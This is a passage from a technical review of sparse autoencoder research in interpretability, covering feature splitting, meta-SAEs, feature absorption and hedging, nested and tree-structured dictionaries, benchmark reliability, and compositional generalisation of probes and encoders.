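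The main experiment used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. There are too many possible swaps to test them all, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. They called latents below 0.7 novel and the rest reconstruction latents. Adding a latent usually reduced the error if it was novel and increased it otherwise. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the threshold was 0.4.

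When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the larger SAE were novel. One fired on "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent. So small SAEs miss some information altogether instead of representing it coarsely. This is consistent with the first view, because a dictionary with 768 entries is too small to hold a long list of features.

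The reconstruction latents are harder to reconcile with that view. Sometimes two of them replaced one latent in the smaller SAE, which is ordinary splitting. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Swapping in these groups of latents almost always lowered the number of active latents, as expected if larger SAEs merge parts to increase sparsity.

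The similarity threshold could understate the amount of merging. An equal mixture of two orthogonal directions has a similarity of 0.707 with each, just above the threshold, but an equal mixture of three has a similarity of only 0.577 with each. A latent that combines three old latents could therefore count as novel without adding anything new.

### An SAE trained on a dictionary

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. This meta-SAE rebuilds each dictionary column $w_j$ as

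$$w_j \approx c + \sum_l s_{jl}\, u_l,$$

where the $u_l$ are the directions of the meta-latents, most of the strengths $s_{jl}$ are zero, and $c$ is a constant. The data were the 49,152 columns of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each column.

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for "Rugby" decomposed into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent out of five. It picked correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, against 20 per cent by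 chance.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Many latents in the large SAE are therefore close to sparse combinations of latents in a small one.

The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the columns, much more than unrelated directions would. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 2,304 others has a cosine similarity of about 0.14, so four such matches would explain roughly 8 per cent. Training the meta-SAE on random columns would raise that figure, but probably not close to 55 per cent.

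However, this doesn't show that the network represents Einstein by adding "scientist" to "German". Bricken and colleagues suggest that related features have similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. If the network had separate features for Einstein and Marie Curie, both would make words about physics more likely, so their directions could overlap. A meta-SAE might then describe both directions sparsely using a "scientist" component, even if the network never used that component separately.

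The meta-latents do not explain the other 45 per cent of the variance, so a typical column has a similarity of about 0.74 with its decomposition and a remainder of length 0.67. Most of Einstein's meta-latents would also apply to Max Planck, and whatever distinguishes the two men may lie in that remainder. To show that "German" is a part of "Einstein", one would have to change the "German" component alone and check that the network's output changes as it does for other Germans.

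### Agreement between runs

The evidence on uniqueness is mixed. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a match with a similarity above 0.7. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose put the figure at 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights. They found similar disagreement in three language models and several kinds of SAE, but SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. The GPT-2 SAEs also used a sparsity penalty, which may partly explain their higher agreement, as may the smaller model and dictionaries.

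Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. That is sensible advice, but such a list could exist even if separate runs agree little. If a network had a million features and each run found a random 131,000 of them, two runs would share only 13 per cent of their latents, even though every latent was correct. They would share more if both runs were more likely to find features that occur often.

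Agreement between SAEs also does not show that their latents are features the network learned. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs from two one-layer models with different random seeds. The typical latent in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as evidence that the features are real, or at least reproducible. But two networks trained on the same text could also give similar latents because of regularities in the text.

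Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much an SAE can find in an untrained network. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A larger language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled latent and used that explanation to judge which words should activate it.

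For many models and layers, the explanations predicted the latents' activity about as well in the random networks as in the trained ones. Their predictions were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The trained and random networks were easier to tell apart when they were small, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer models.

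In the random networks, each latent tended to fire on one word or a few at every depth, while in the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words. The simple latents are not necessarily mistakes, because even a random network gives each word a consistent vector and passes some of that information on. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve, or perhaps amplify, sparse structure already present in the text. So a latent can be easy to explain, and may well recur from run to run, without being something the network learned to compute.

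### When a combination counts as a part

Some combinations clearly deserve a feature of their own. A nest egg is a sum of money, which no mixture of "nest" and "egg" conveys. To apply this idea more generally, we can write the activation for an input with two features as

$$h = b + f_1v_1 + f_2v_2 + u,$$

where $u$ appears only when both features are present. If $u$ is zero, a latent for the pair is just shorthand for its parts. If it isn't, the network records something about the combination that the parts leave out.

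A puzzling finding suggests that this test is too easy to pass. In an online discussion of a Google DeepMind paper, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah claimed that a language model that linearly represents two features will also linearly represent their exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of them is present. He thought this held even for unrelated features, where the model had no obvious use for the exclusive-or. Marks (2024) found the claim so implausible that he ran experiments to refute it, but the results, reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, supported it.

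The result is surprising because addition alone cannot produce it. Let $a$ and $b$ equal 1 when each feature is present and 0 otherwise. Then

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for exclusive-or. If the network only adds $a v_a + b v_b$, the four possible activations are the corners of a parallelogram, and no linear readout can select two opposite corners. It needs an extra direction that depends on the product $ab$, like the vector $u$ above.

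There are surely too many exclusive-ors for the network to have learned each one because it was useful. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, and $n$ features have close to $2^n$ exclusive-ors if we include those of three or more features. Marks considered two kinds of explanation, that exclusive-ors are useful to the network or that they are an accidental by-product of other computations.

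A commenter on Marks's post suggested how an accident could happen. Some neurons probably respond to both features and become saturated when both are present. Suppose a neuron has the value $n = 0$ for neither feature, 1 for either one and 1.5 for both. A probe can then compute

$$4n - 3(a + b),$$

which is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. The network has not devoted anything to the exclusive-or, but the information is there because the neuron does not add its inputs exactly. Another idea was that the probe combines weak signals from many other features that happen to correlate with combinations of $a$ and $b$.

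No later work appears to have settled which explanation is right. One proposed test was to train a small network on a task with known features and no reason to compute their exclusive-ors, then probe the network for those exclusive-ors.

Linear readability also does not determine which features are basic, because $b$ is the exclusive-or of $a$ and $a \oplus b$, and any two of the three determine the third. Sparsity sometimes gives a reason to prefer one pair. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is present in 1 per cent of inputs, their exclusive-or is present in about 2 per cent. Recording $a$ and $b$ then takes an average of 0.02 active features per input, while recording $a$ and $a \oplus b$ takes about 0.03. But if $a$ and $b$ are each present in half of all inputs, so is their exclusive-or, and sparsity gives no reason to prefer any pair.

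The choice has practical consequences for probes. If $b$ is absent from all the training examples, $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are identical there, and a probe meant to detect $a$ could learn $a \oplus b$ instead. It would then give the wrong answer whenever $b$ was present. Probes might avoid this error if the basic features have larger effects on the activations, because probes would then tend to find those features first. Marks noted that it is not obvious why the basic features should have larger effects.

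A better test of whether a combination is a part would also check whether the network uses it. By that standard, the latent for digits in base64 probably counts as a part, because it is associated with a distinct prediction, but an exclusive-or that only a probe uses does not.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues instead define parts by how economically they describe the data. Their atomic features are those in the exact, sparse dictionary that their theorem about rival dictionaries assumes. The theorem justifies calling them atomic because, if the data are varied enough, any rival with the same number of directions and the same limit on active features must be the same dictionary. By this definition, "red square" is a part only if it belongs to the sparse dictionary for all the inputs.

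The theorem does not show that language models have such a dictionary. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusion is so strong that one could take it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. They therefore derive three predictions and test them on the SAEs they trained on 90 million texts for the two embedding models. The first two predictions are that common features should persist in larger SAEs and recur in SAEs trained on different texts. Besides the matches already described, they found that more common latents were more likely to persist. Larger SAEs also kept about as many general latents as smaller SAEs and added rarer latents.

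The third and most distinctive prediction is that a general feature lost through splitting should return in a sufficiently large SAE, alongside its more specific versions. Peng and colleagues tested this with first letters of words, the geography of cities, and biological species. For each category, they found the latent that best detected it and measured that latent's accuracy on held-out examples. The two largest SAEs had the highest average accuracy at every level of the hierarchies.

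The prefix "a" shows the pattern the researchers were looking for. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of examples on which a latent was active.

| Latents in the SAE | What the latent mainly detects | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | "a", with many gaps | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
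| 131,072 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", which are latents that mix several atomic features. If an SAE has only one latent for a family of features, it learns the general feature with a little of each specific one mixed in. With a few more, it learns mixtures such as "a" plus "ab", none of which covers the whole family. With enough latents, it can represent each feature separately.

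The larger SAEs could also use more active latents for each text. The four smallest could use 32, the next three 64 and the two largest 128. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the dip for "a" disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This supports their broader view that the right sparsity setting recovers the parts, but it weakens the evidence that general features return because the dictionary has grown.

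Even in theory, the correct set is less definite when one feature implies another. Suppose feature $j$ never appears without feature $i$. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$f_i v_i + f_j v_j = (f_i + \lambda f_j)\,v_i + f_j\,(v_j - \lambda v_i).$$

The right-hand side uses a different direction for feature $j$ but is just as sparse, and both features are active on the same inputs as before. For such features, the theorem can therefore guarantee only that we recover when each one is active, not a unique direction for it.

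The theory of atoms and the meta-SAE experiment also differ over which dictionary is basic. Leask and colleagues describe the latents of a large SAE as combinations from a small dictionary. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, using the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms and describing smaller SAEs' latents as mixtures of them. For example, one latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and it decomposed into separate latents from the largest SAE. This is a convincing account of that latent, but choosing the largest SAE as the standard does not show that its own latents are atomic.

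The choice has some independent support. Among latents that detect prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest SAE. If the latents were still mixtures containing a common "a" component, they should have remained similar. Peng and colleagues also found that the largest SAEs for the two embedding models shared about 11,000 features, or 8 per cent, counting features as shared if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. Repeating the tests on an embedding model with random weights would show how much of this agreement comes from the texts alone.

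The two results may be compatible. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained averaged between 35 and 44 active latents at every size, so the larger SAEs had many more latents but could not use many more at once. Those are the conditions under which Peng and colleagues expect molecules. A direct test would be to retrain the SAE with 49,152 latents at several levels of sparsity and fit a meta-SAE to each. If "Einstein" is a molecule, its direction should share less with those of other scientists when more latents can be active. If its direction still decomposes as well as before, the explanation probably lies in how the network arranges related features, and allowing more active latents would not bring the SAE any closer to a set of atoms.

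## What methods find when one feature implies another

The feature "dog" implies the feature "animal", but not the reverse. In such a pair, the general feature is the parent and the specific one is the child. The arguments that an SAE should recover the parts don't apply to such pairs, because they assume that each feature sometimes appears without the other. More data would not help, since the child never appears without the parent.

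### Why the general latent develops gaps

Suppose "animal" and "dog" have orthogonal directions $v_a$ and $v_d$, each with strength 1 when present. A cat gives the activation $v_a$ and a dog gives $v_a + v_d$. An SAE with one latent for each part needs two active latents for a dog. But it can also keep $v_a$ as its first dictionary column, use $(v_a + v_d)/\sqrt2$ as its second, and compute the latents as

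$$z_a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle v_a - v_d,\, h\rangle\big), \qquad z_d = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,\langle v_d,\, h\rangle\big).$$

The two latents are 1 and 0 on a cat, and 0 and $\sqrt2$ on a dog. Both reconstructions are exact, but a dog now needs only one active latent, and the sum of its latents falls from 2 to 1.41.

A latent for "red square" lowers the sparsity penalty by as much as one that combines "dog" and "animal", but the SAE needs it in addition to the latents for "red" and "square", because those features also occur separately. "Dog" never occurs without "animal", so the combined latent can replace the one for "dog", and the SAE needs no extra latents. The "animal" latent then means "animal, except dogs", an effect called feature absorption.

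Even when the strengths vary, an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by moving some of the parent's direction into the child's column, without changing the reconstruction. If "animal" has strength $f_a$ and "dog" has strength $f_d$, the column for "dog" can point along $v_d + \mu v_a$ while the "animal" latent falls to $f_a - \mu f_d$, as long as that is never negative. After rescaling the "dog" column to length 1, the latents add up to $f_a + (\sqrt{1+\mu^2} - \mu)f_d$. This is less than $f_a + f_d$ for any positive $\mu$, so some absorption always lowers an L1 penalty. The general latent may then become weaker on dogs without switching off. Absorption lowers a penalty on the number of active latents only when the general latent switches off.

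Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and demonstrated it in a toy model. They trained an SAE with four latents on sums of four orthogonal features, one present on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rare features appear only alongside the common one, still on 5 per cent of inputs. The SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

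### Measuring absorption with spelling

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words. The word "short" implies "starts with S", so a latent for the word can absorb the feature for the letter. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and asked it for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations and found the SAE latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. None of the SAEs detected first letters as well as the probes did.

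One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent for "short" fired, whose dictionary column had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But this latent was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

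The researchers then checked whether the model used this contribution. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the "short" latent's contribution. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that information can be present even when the latent for it is inactive.

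The absorption rate measures how often this happens. For each letter, one finds the latent or small group of latents that best detects it, then the words that all of these latents miss but the probe classifies correctly. Such a word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer has a similarity to the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

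Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate rose with the number of latents and fell as more of them could be active at once. When few could be active, the letter latents were precise but missed many words. Allowing more to be active reduced the number of missed words but also made the letter latents fire on more wrong ones.

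The rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out words on which several latents share the absorbed direction, and words on which the general latent fires weakly. The calculation above predicts such weak firing when strengths vary. The rate also cannot be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to another position. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, so the evidence that absorption exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. Such gaps in a latent's firing would matter a great deal if someone relied on that latent alone to detect deceptive behaviour, for example.

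### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that narrow SAEs have the opposite problem. When an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, that feature's latent also picks up some of the other, which they call feature hedging.

Their simplest example has one latent and two features. "Animal" is present on 25 per cent of inputs, and a fifth of those also contain "dog". Suppose the latent points along $v_a + t\,v_d$ and the encoder uses the same direction, with no biases. The average reconstruction error is then

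$$0.30 - \frac{0.20 + 0.05(1+t)^2}{1+t^2}.$$

A pure "animal" latent has $t = 0$ and an error of 0.05. The error is lowest, at about 0.038, when $t \approx 0.24$. This is close to the experimental result, where the latent's similarity to "dog" was about a quarter of its similarity to "animal". The latent mixes the two features because the squared error is lower when it reconstructs both imperfectly than when it reconstructs only one well. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent this, since the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as a pure one.

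Hedging also occurs when neither feature implies the other. When "dog" could appear alone but was more common with "animal", the latent mixed the two under a weak penalty but not under a strong one. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature, even under a strong penalty. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features in each of these cases.

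| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction loss |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Features with a latent of their own | Both | Only one |
| Effect of a child on the parent's encoder weights | Subtracts the child's direction | Adds the child's direction |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

To estimate hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues took a trained SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. If an old latent's dictionary column contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the column should lose that part. They measured how far the old columns moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and found much more hedging at widths of 4,096 and below, but some even in the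 widest. When they added a single latent in one case, it came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction tracked the HTML attribute "rel", which links pages to style sheets and other files. This looks like a parent latent losing part of a child feature, as hedging predicts.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed in 2025. It orders the latents and trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the one before. With weights added for each level, the loss is

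$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\Big(\lVert h - \hat h_m\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\Big),$$

where $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. The original version gives every level a weight of 1.

This discourages absorption because the smaller dictionaries must reconstruct the input without the later latents. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only "animal" and the outer one adds "dog". If the "animal" latent is silent on a dog, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1. With an outer weight of 1, the absorbed dictionary has a higher loss than the dictionary of parts when

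$$\beta(1-\lambda) > (2-\sqrt2)\,\lambda,$$

where $\beta$ is the inner weight. For $\lambda = 0.1$, an inner weight of about 0.07 is enough.

But the inner dictionary is also a narrow SAE, so its "animal" latent tends to include some "dog". Chanin and colleagues describe the Matryoshka SAE as exchanging absorption for hedging, and their own version adjusts the weights $\beta_m$ to balance the two. In a toy model with one parent and three children, training the inner latent only on its own reconstruction produced hedging, and removing the inner loss produced absorption. An inner weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly, because hedging added about as much of the child features to the parent's encoder as absorption subtracted.

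The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents, making each dictionary's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger one's. A multiple of around 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary a weight of 0.32, did better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on feature splitting and two other measures, and its absorption score remained good. The researchers warn that a single weight per level cannot always balance every parent feature with its children, and suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

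### Linking each child to a parent

Training a Matryoshka SAE tends to put general latents first but does not identify their children. Researchers usually identify them by activation coverage, the share of a candidate child's active inputs on which the candidate parent is also active. *Tree SAE* shows that this measure can be misleading. One latent with no clear meaning fired on 20 per cent of tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents. Another responded mainly to words for times, such as "morning", but also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those political words looked like its child.

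The proposed remedy requires that both latents also help represent the child concept. To test this, researchers train a probe to detect the inputs that activate the child concept, then check whether both latents' dictionary columns are similar to the probe's direction. In the example, the columns for times and political words fail this check.

Tree SAE builds the links into the network. It arranges the latents in layers and assigns each one either to a parent in an earlier layer or to the root, which imposes no restriction. If latent $i$ has parent $p(i)$, its value becomes

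$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_{p(i)}^* > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A "dog" latent under "animal" can fire only when "animal" does, so absorbing "animal" would not reduce the number of active latents. This does not protect against absorption if training assigns "dog" to the root. Each layer, together with the layers before it, must also reconstruct the input, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

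A latent assigned to a rarely active parent may get almost no training, so Tree SAE periodically moves dead latents to parents that are often active or leave large errors. In a four-layer version, this lowered the share of dead latents to almost zero in every layer. Without it, 8 per cent of the latents in one layer remained dead. *Tree SAE* still lists having more dead latents than other SAEs as a limitation.

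The experiments used GPT-2 small and SAEs with about 24,000 latents, of which between 32 and 80 were active on average. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar amounts of absorption, and both had less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAE reconstructed the activations better than the other two. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3 per cent of the time. Tree SAE also found many more pairs that met both conditions for a parent and child, but this comparison favours Tree SAE because its architecture and loss promote the same two conditions that the score measures.

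### When is one general latent cheaper?

None of this predicts how strong a sparsity penalty must be before an SAE gives up on separate latents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for one kind of hierarchy. They give a family of concepts, such as fruits, a shared direction $v$, and give each member the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. All the $r_i$ have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other and to $v$. An input with $k$ members active is then

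$$x = kv + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of active members.

With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, a dictionary with one latent per member costs $\lambda k$ and reconstructs the input exactly. A single latent for the family costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the threshold is 0.50 for two active members and 0.31 for five.

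Zhang and colleagues call this absorption, but here the general latent replaces the specific ones, the reverse of what happened in the spelling experiments. The member latents in this model already contain the shared direction, much as the "dog" latent does after absorption. The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not predict the gaps found in the 2024 study. When only one member is active, as with a word that has one identity and one first letter, one latent per member is always better, so the formula gives no threshold.

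On synthetic data, the threshold was within 15 per cent of the observed transition in all 30 settings, with a median error of 2.6 per cent. This isn't strong evidence, because the test compared the losses of the same two dictionaries on each sample without training an SAE. It mainly checked that one typical value of $k$ can replace the whole distribution. In trained TopK SAEs, the transition came within one active latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. The four failures were all in the largest families, where the SAEs kept a general latent alongside more specific ones.

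The results on Pythia-160M are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 families of nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. Before the experiment, they registered a prediction that in families with a higher estimated threshold, the same latent would less often be the most active for every member, with a correlation of −0.6 or below. The actual correlation was +0.41. Replications gave +0.12 at another site in the model and +0.49 in a larger Pythia model. The researchers attribute much of this to family size, since one latent is more likely to be the most active for every member of a small family by chance.

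The researchers then developed a different measure, which compares how well the dictionary's columns match a family's shared direction and its members' directions. After controlling for family size, its correlation with the threshold was −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. They then tested it on new families without changing the method, and the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these correlations.

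So the new measure found a real pattern, but it may not be the one in the theory. The estimated threshold uses family size in place of the number of active members. Controlling for family size leaves mainly $\alpha$, so the correlation could reflect how similar the members' activations are, regardless of the penalty's effect. Adding a family's shared direction to the activations changed the model's output by the same median amount (0.052) as adding a member's direction, so the intervention does not show that the model uses the shared direction separately.

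### How far to trust the scores

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide synthetic activations with known features, on a larger and more realistic scale than the toy models. They regard it as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails when the activations really are sums of features is unlikely to work on a real model. The standard version has 16,384 features, of which 10,880 form 128 trees. Each parent has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one of the four can be active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, and feature strengths vary.

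Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations, using five designs, including the Matryoshka SAE. When each dictionary column was matched to a different true direction, the average cosine similarity was between 0.56 and 0.79 for almost all the SAEs. Their task was harder than that of the toy SAEs that recovered their features nearly perfectly, because the dictionary has room for only a quarter of the features and many of the features are correlated. These are the conditions that lead to hedging.

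The study's main purpose was to audit the scores that researchers use to compare SAEs on language models. Chanin included an oracle with the true directions and exact strengths of the first 4,096 features. He also used deliberately damaged SAEs, one with its dictionary columns shuffled and others with random weights.

Two scores did badly. Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting a few latents stops a probe from relying on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when predicting a profession. At its standard setting, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting a few latents damages the probe for one class but not those for related classes. At its standard setting, its correlation with how well the dictionary matched the true directions was −0.03. The correlation was +0.42 when computed from features too rare for the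 SAEs to be expected to learn, where a sound score should not track quality.

Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a concept, tracked true quality much better. But its accuracy for single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, so it could hardly separate a good SAE from a mediocre one. It also does not use the dictionary. The table shows some of the scores for an SAE from Gemma Scope and two damaged versions of it. Automated interpretation rates written explanations of latents, as Heap and colleagues did. The last score measures whether an attribute, such as a city's country, can be edited without changing others.

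| SAE | Sparse probing | Automated interpretation | Separating attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled dictionary | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same sparsity | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the dictionary makes the reconstruction meaningless, yet the first two scores barely change because they depend only on when latents fire. Absorption and hedging both alter the dictionary columns, so these scores can miss much of the damage.

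Small differences between similar SAEs are also unreliable. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. On only seven of 34 measures were the differences between variants clearly larger than random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This weakens part of the case for adjusting the Matryoshka weights. Targeted probe perturbation was one of the measures that improved, while spurious correlation removal was, puzzlingly, better with larger inner weights. But the original study trained ten SAEs for each setting, so noise between runs is less of a concern there than what the scores measure.

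The audit did not cover the absorption rate, because that metric measures one failure rather than overall quality. SynthSAEBench could help check the metric, since it records exactly when each parent and child feature is active. One could count how often a parent's latent is inactive while a child is present, and see whether the designs with the lowest absorption rates on spelling also have the fewest of these misses on SynthSAEBench.

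## Whether known parts are recognised in new combinations

A dictionary of combinations can do as well as a dictionary of parts on inputs that resemble the training data, but it can do worse when familiar parts appear in a new combination. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, and the training data contain every combination except green triangles. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, can still reconstruct a green triangle's activation exactly, but a dictionary of the eight other combinations cannot. If the parts have orthogonal directions and latents can't be negative, the second dictionary's best reconstruction uses four latents (the two other green shapes and the two other triangles) and leaves a third of the activation's squared length unexplained.

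Handling new combinations of known parts is called compositional generalisation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested it on synthetic data, for both linear probes and SAEs.

### A straight boundary that bends

The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. Training includes inputs that combine features 1 and 2 and inputs that combine features 2 and 3, while the test inputs combine features 1 and 3. Active features have strengths between 0 and 1, and the task is to tell whether the strength of feature 1, $f_1$, is above 0.5.

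In terms of the features, the boundary is simply $f_1 = 0.5$. To see what happens to it in the activations, we can use the directions

$$v_1 = (2, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

which are 120 degrees apart. An activation that lies between two of them can come only from that pair, as long as strengths cannot be negative, so the features are recoverable. For inputs with features 1 and 2, the boundary is a line through $(1, 0)$ parallel to $v_2$. For inputs with features 1 and 3, it is a line through the same point parallel to $v_3$. The full boundary is therefore V-shaped, and no straight line can match it.

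A linear probe trained on the familiar pairs learns the first line. Since $v_3 = -\tfrac12 v_1 - v_2$, its reading of feature 1 is $f_1 - \tfrac12 f_3$ when feature 2 is absent. The reading never exceeds 0.5 on training inputs with features 2 and 3, so the probe makes no mistakes in training. But if features 1 and 3 both have strength 0.8, the reading is only 0.4. The probe misses every held-out input with $f_1$ between 0.5 and $0.5 + \tfrac12 f_3$, which is a quarter of the held-out inputs. All its errors are false negatives, which would be missed warnings if feature 1 indicated danger.

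Feature 2 is even harder to read linearly. An exact linear reading of it would have to be zero along both $v_1$ and $v_3$, which is impossible in two dimensions unless the reading is zero everywhere. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a linear classifier for this feature did poorly even on familiar pairs. The boundaries would have stayed straight if the feature directions had been linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as features.

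### One pass or many steps

An SAE can make the same mistake as the probe, even if its dictionary is correct. In this example, its latent for feature 1 could be

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3} h_2\right),$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two activations. This equals $f_1$ on every training input, but on the held-out pair it has the same error as the probe.

The encoder applies the same learned weights to every input, which is called amortised inference because the cost of training is spread over all later inputs. Per-input inference instead solves a new problem for each activation vector $h$. With a fixed dictionary $W$ and no constant offset, it looks for the latent values $z$ that minimise

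$$\tfrac12\lVert h - Wz\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

Barin-Pacela and colleagues do this with an algorithm called FISTA, which starts from zero and repeats the update

$$z \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(z + \eta\,W^{\top}(h - Wz)\big).$$

The vector $h - Wz$ is the part of the activation that the current latents don't explain. Multiplying it by $W^{\top}$ measures how well each dictionary column matches it, and the step size $\eta$ controls how far the latents move in response. The threshold function $S_{\eta\lambda}$ then moves each latent towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero. FISTA also adds momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of the previous change. FISTA typically needs 100 to 300 steps, but a later step can switch off a latent that an earlier one switched on by mistake.

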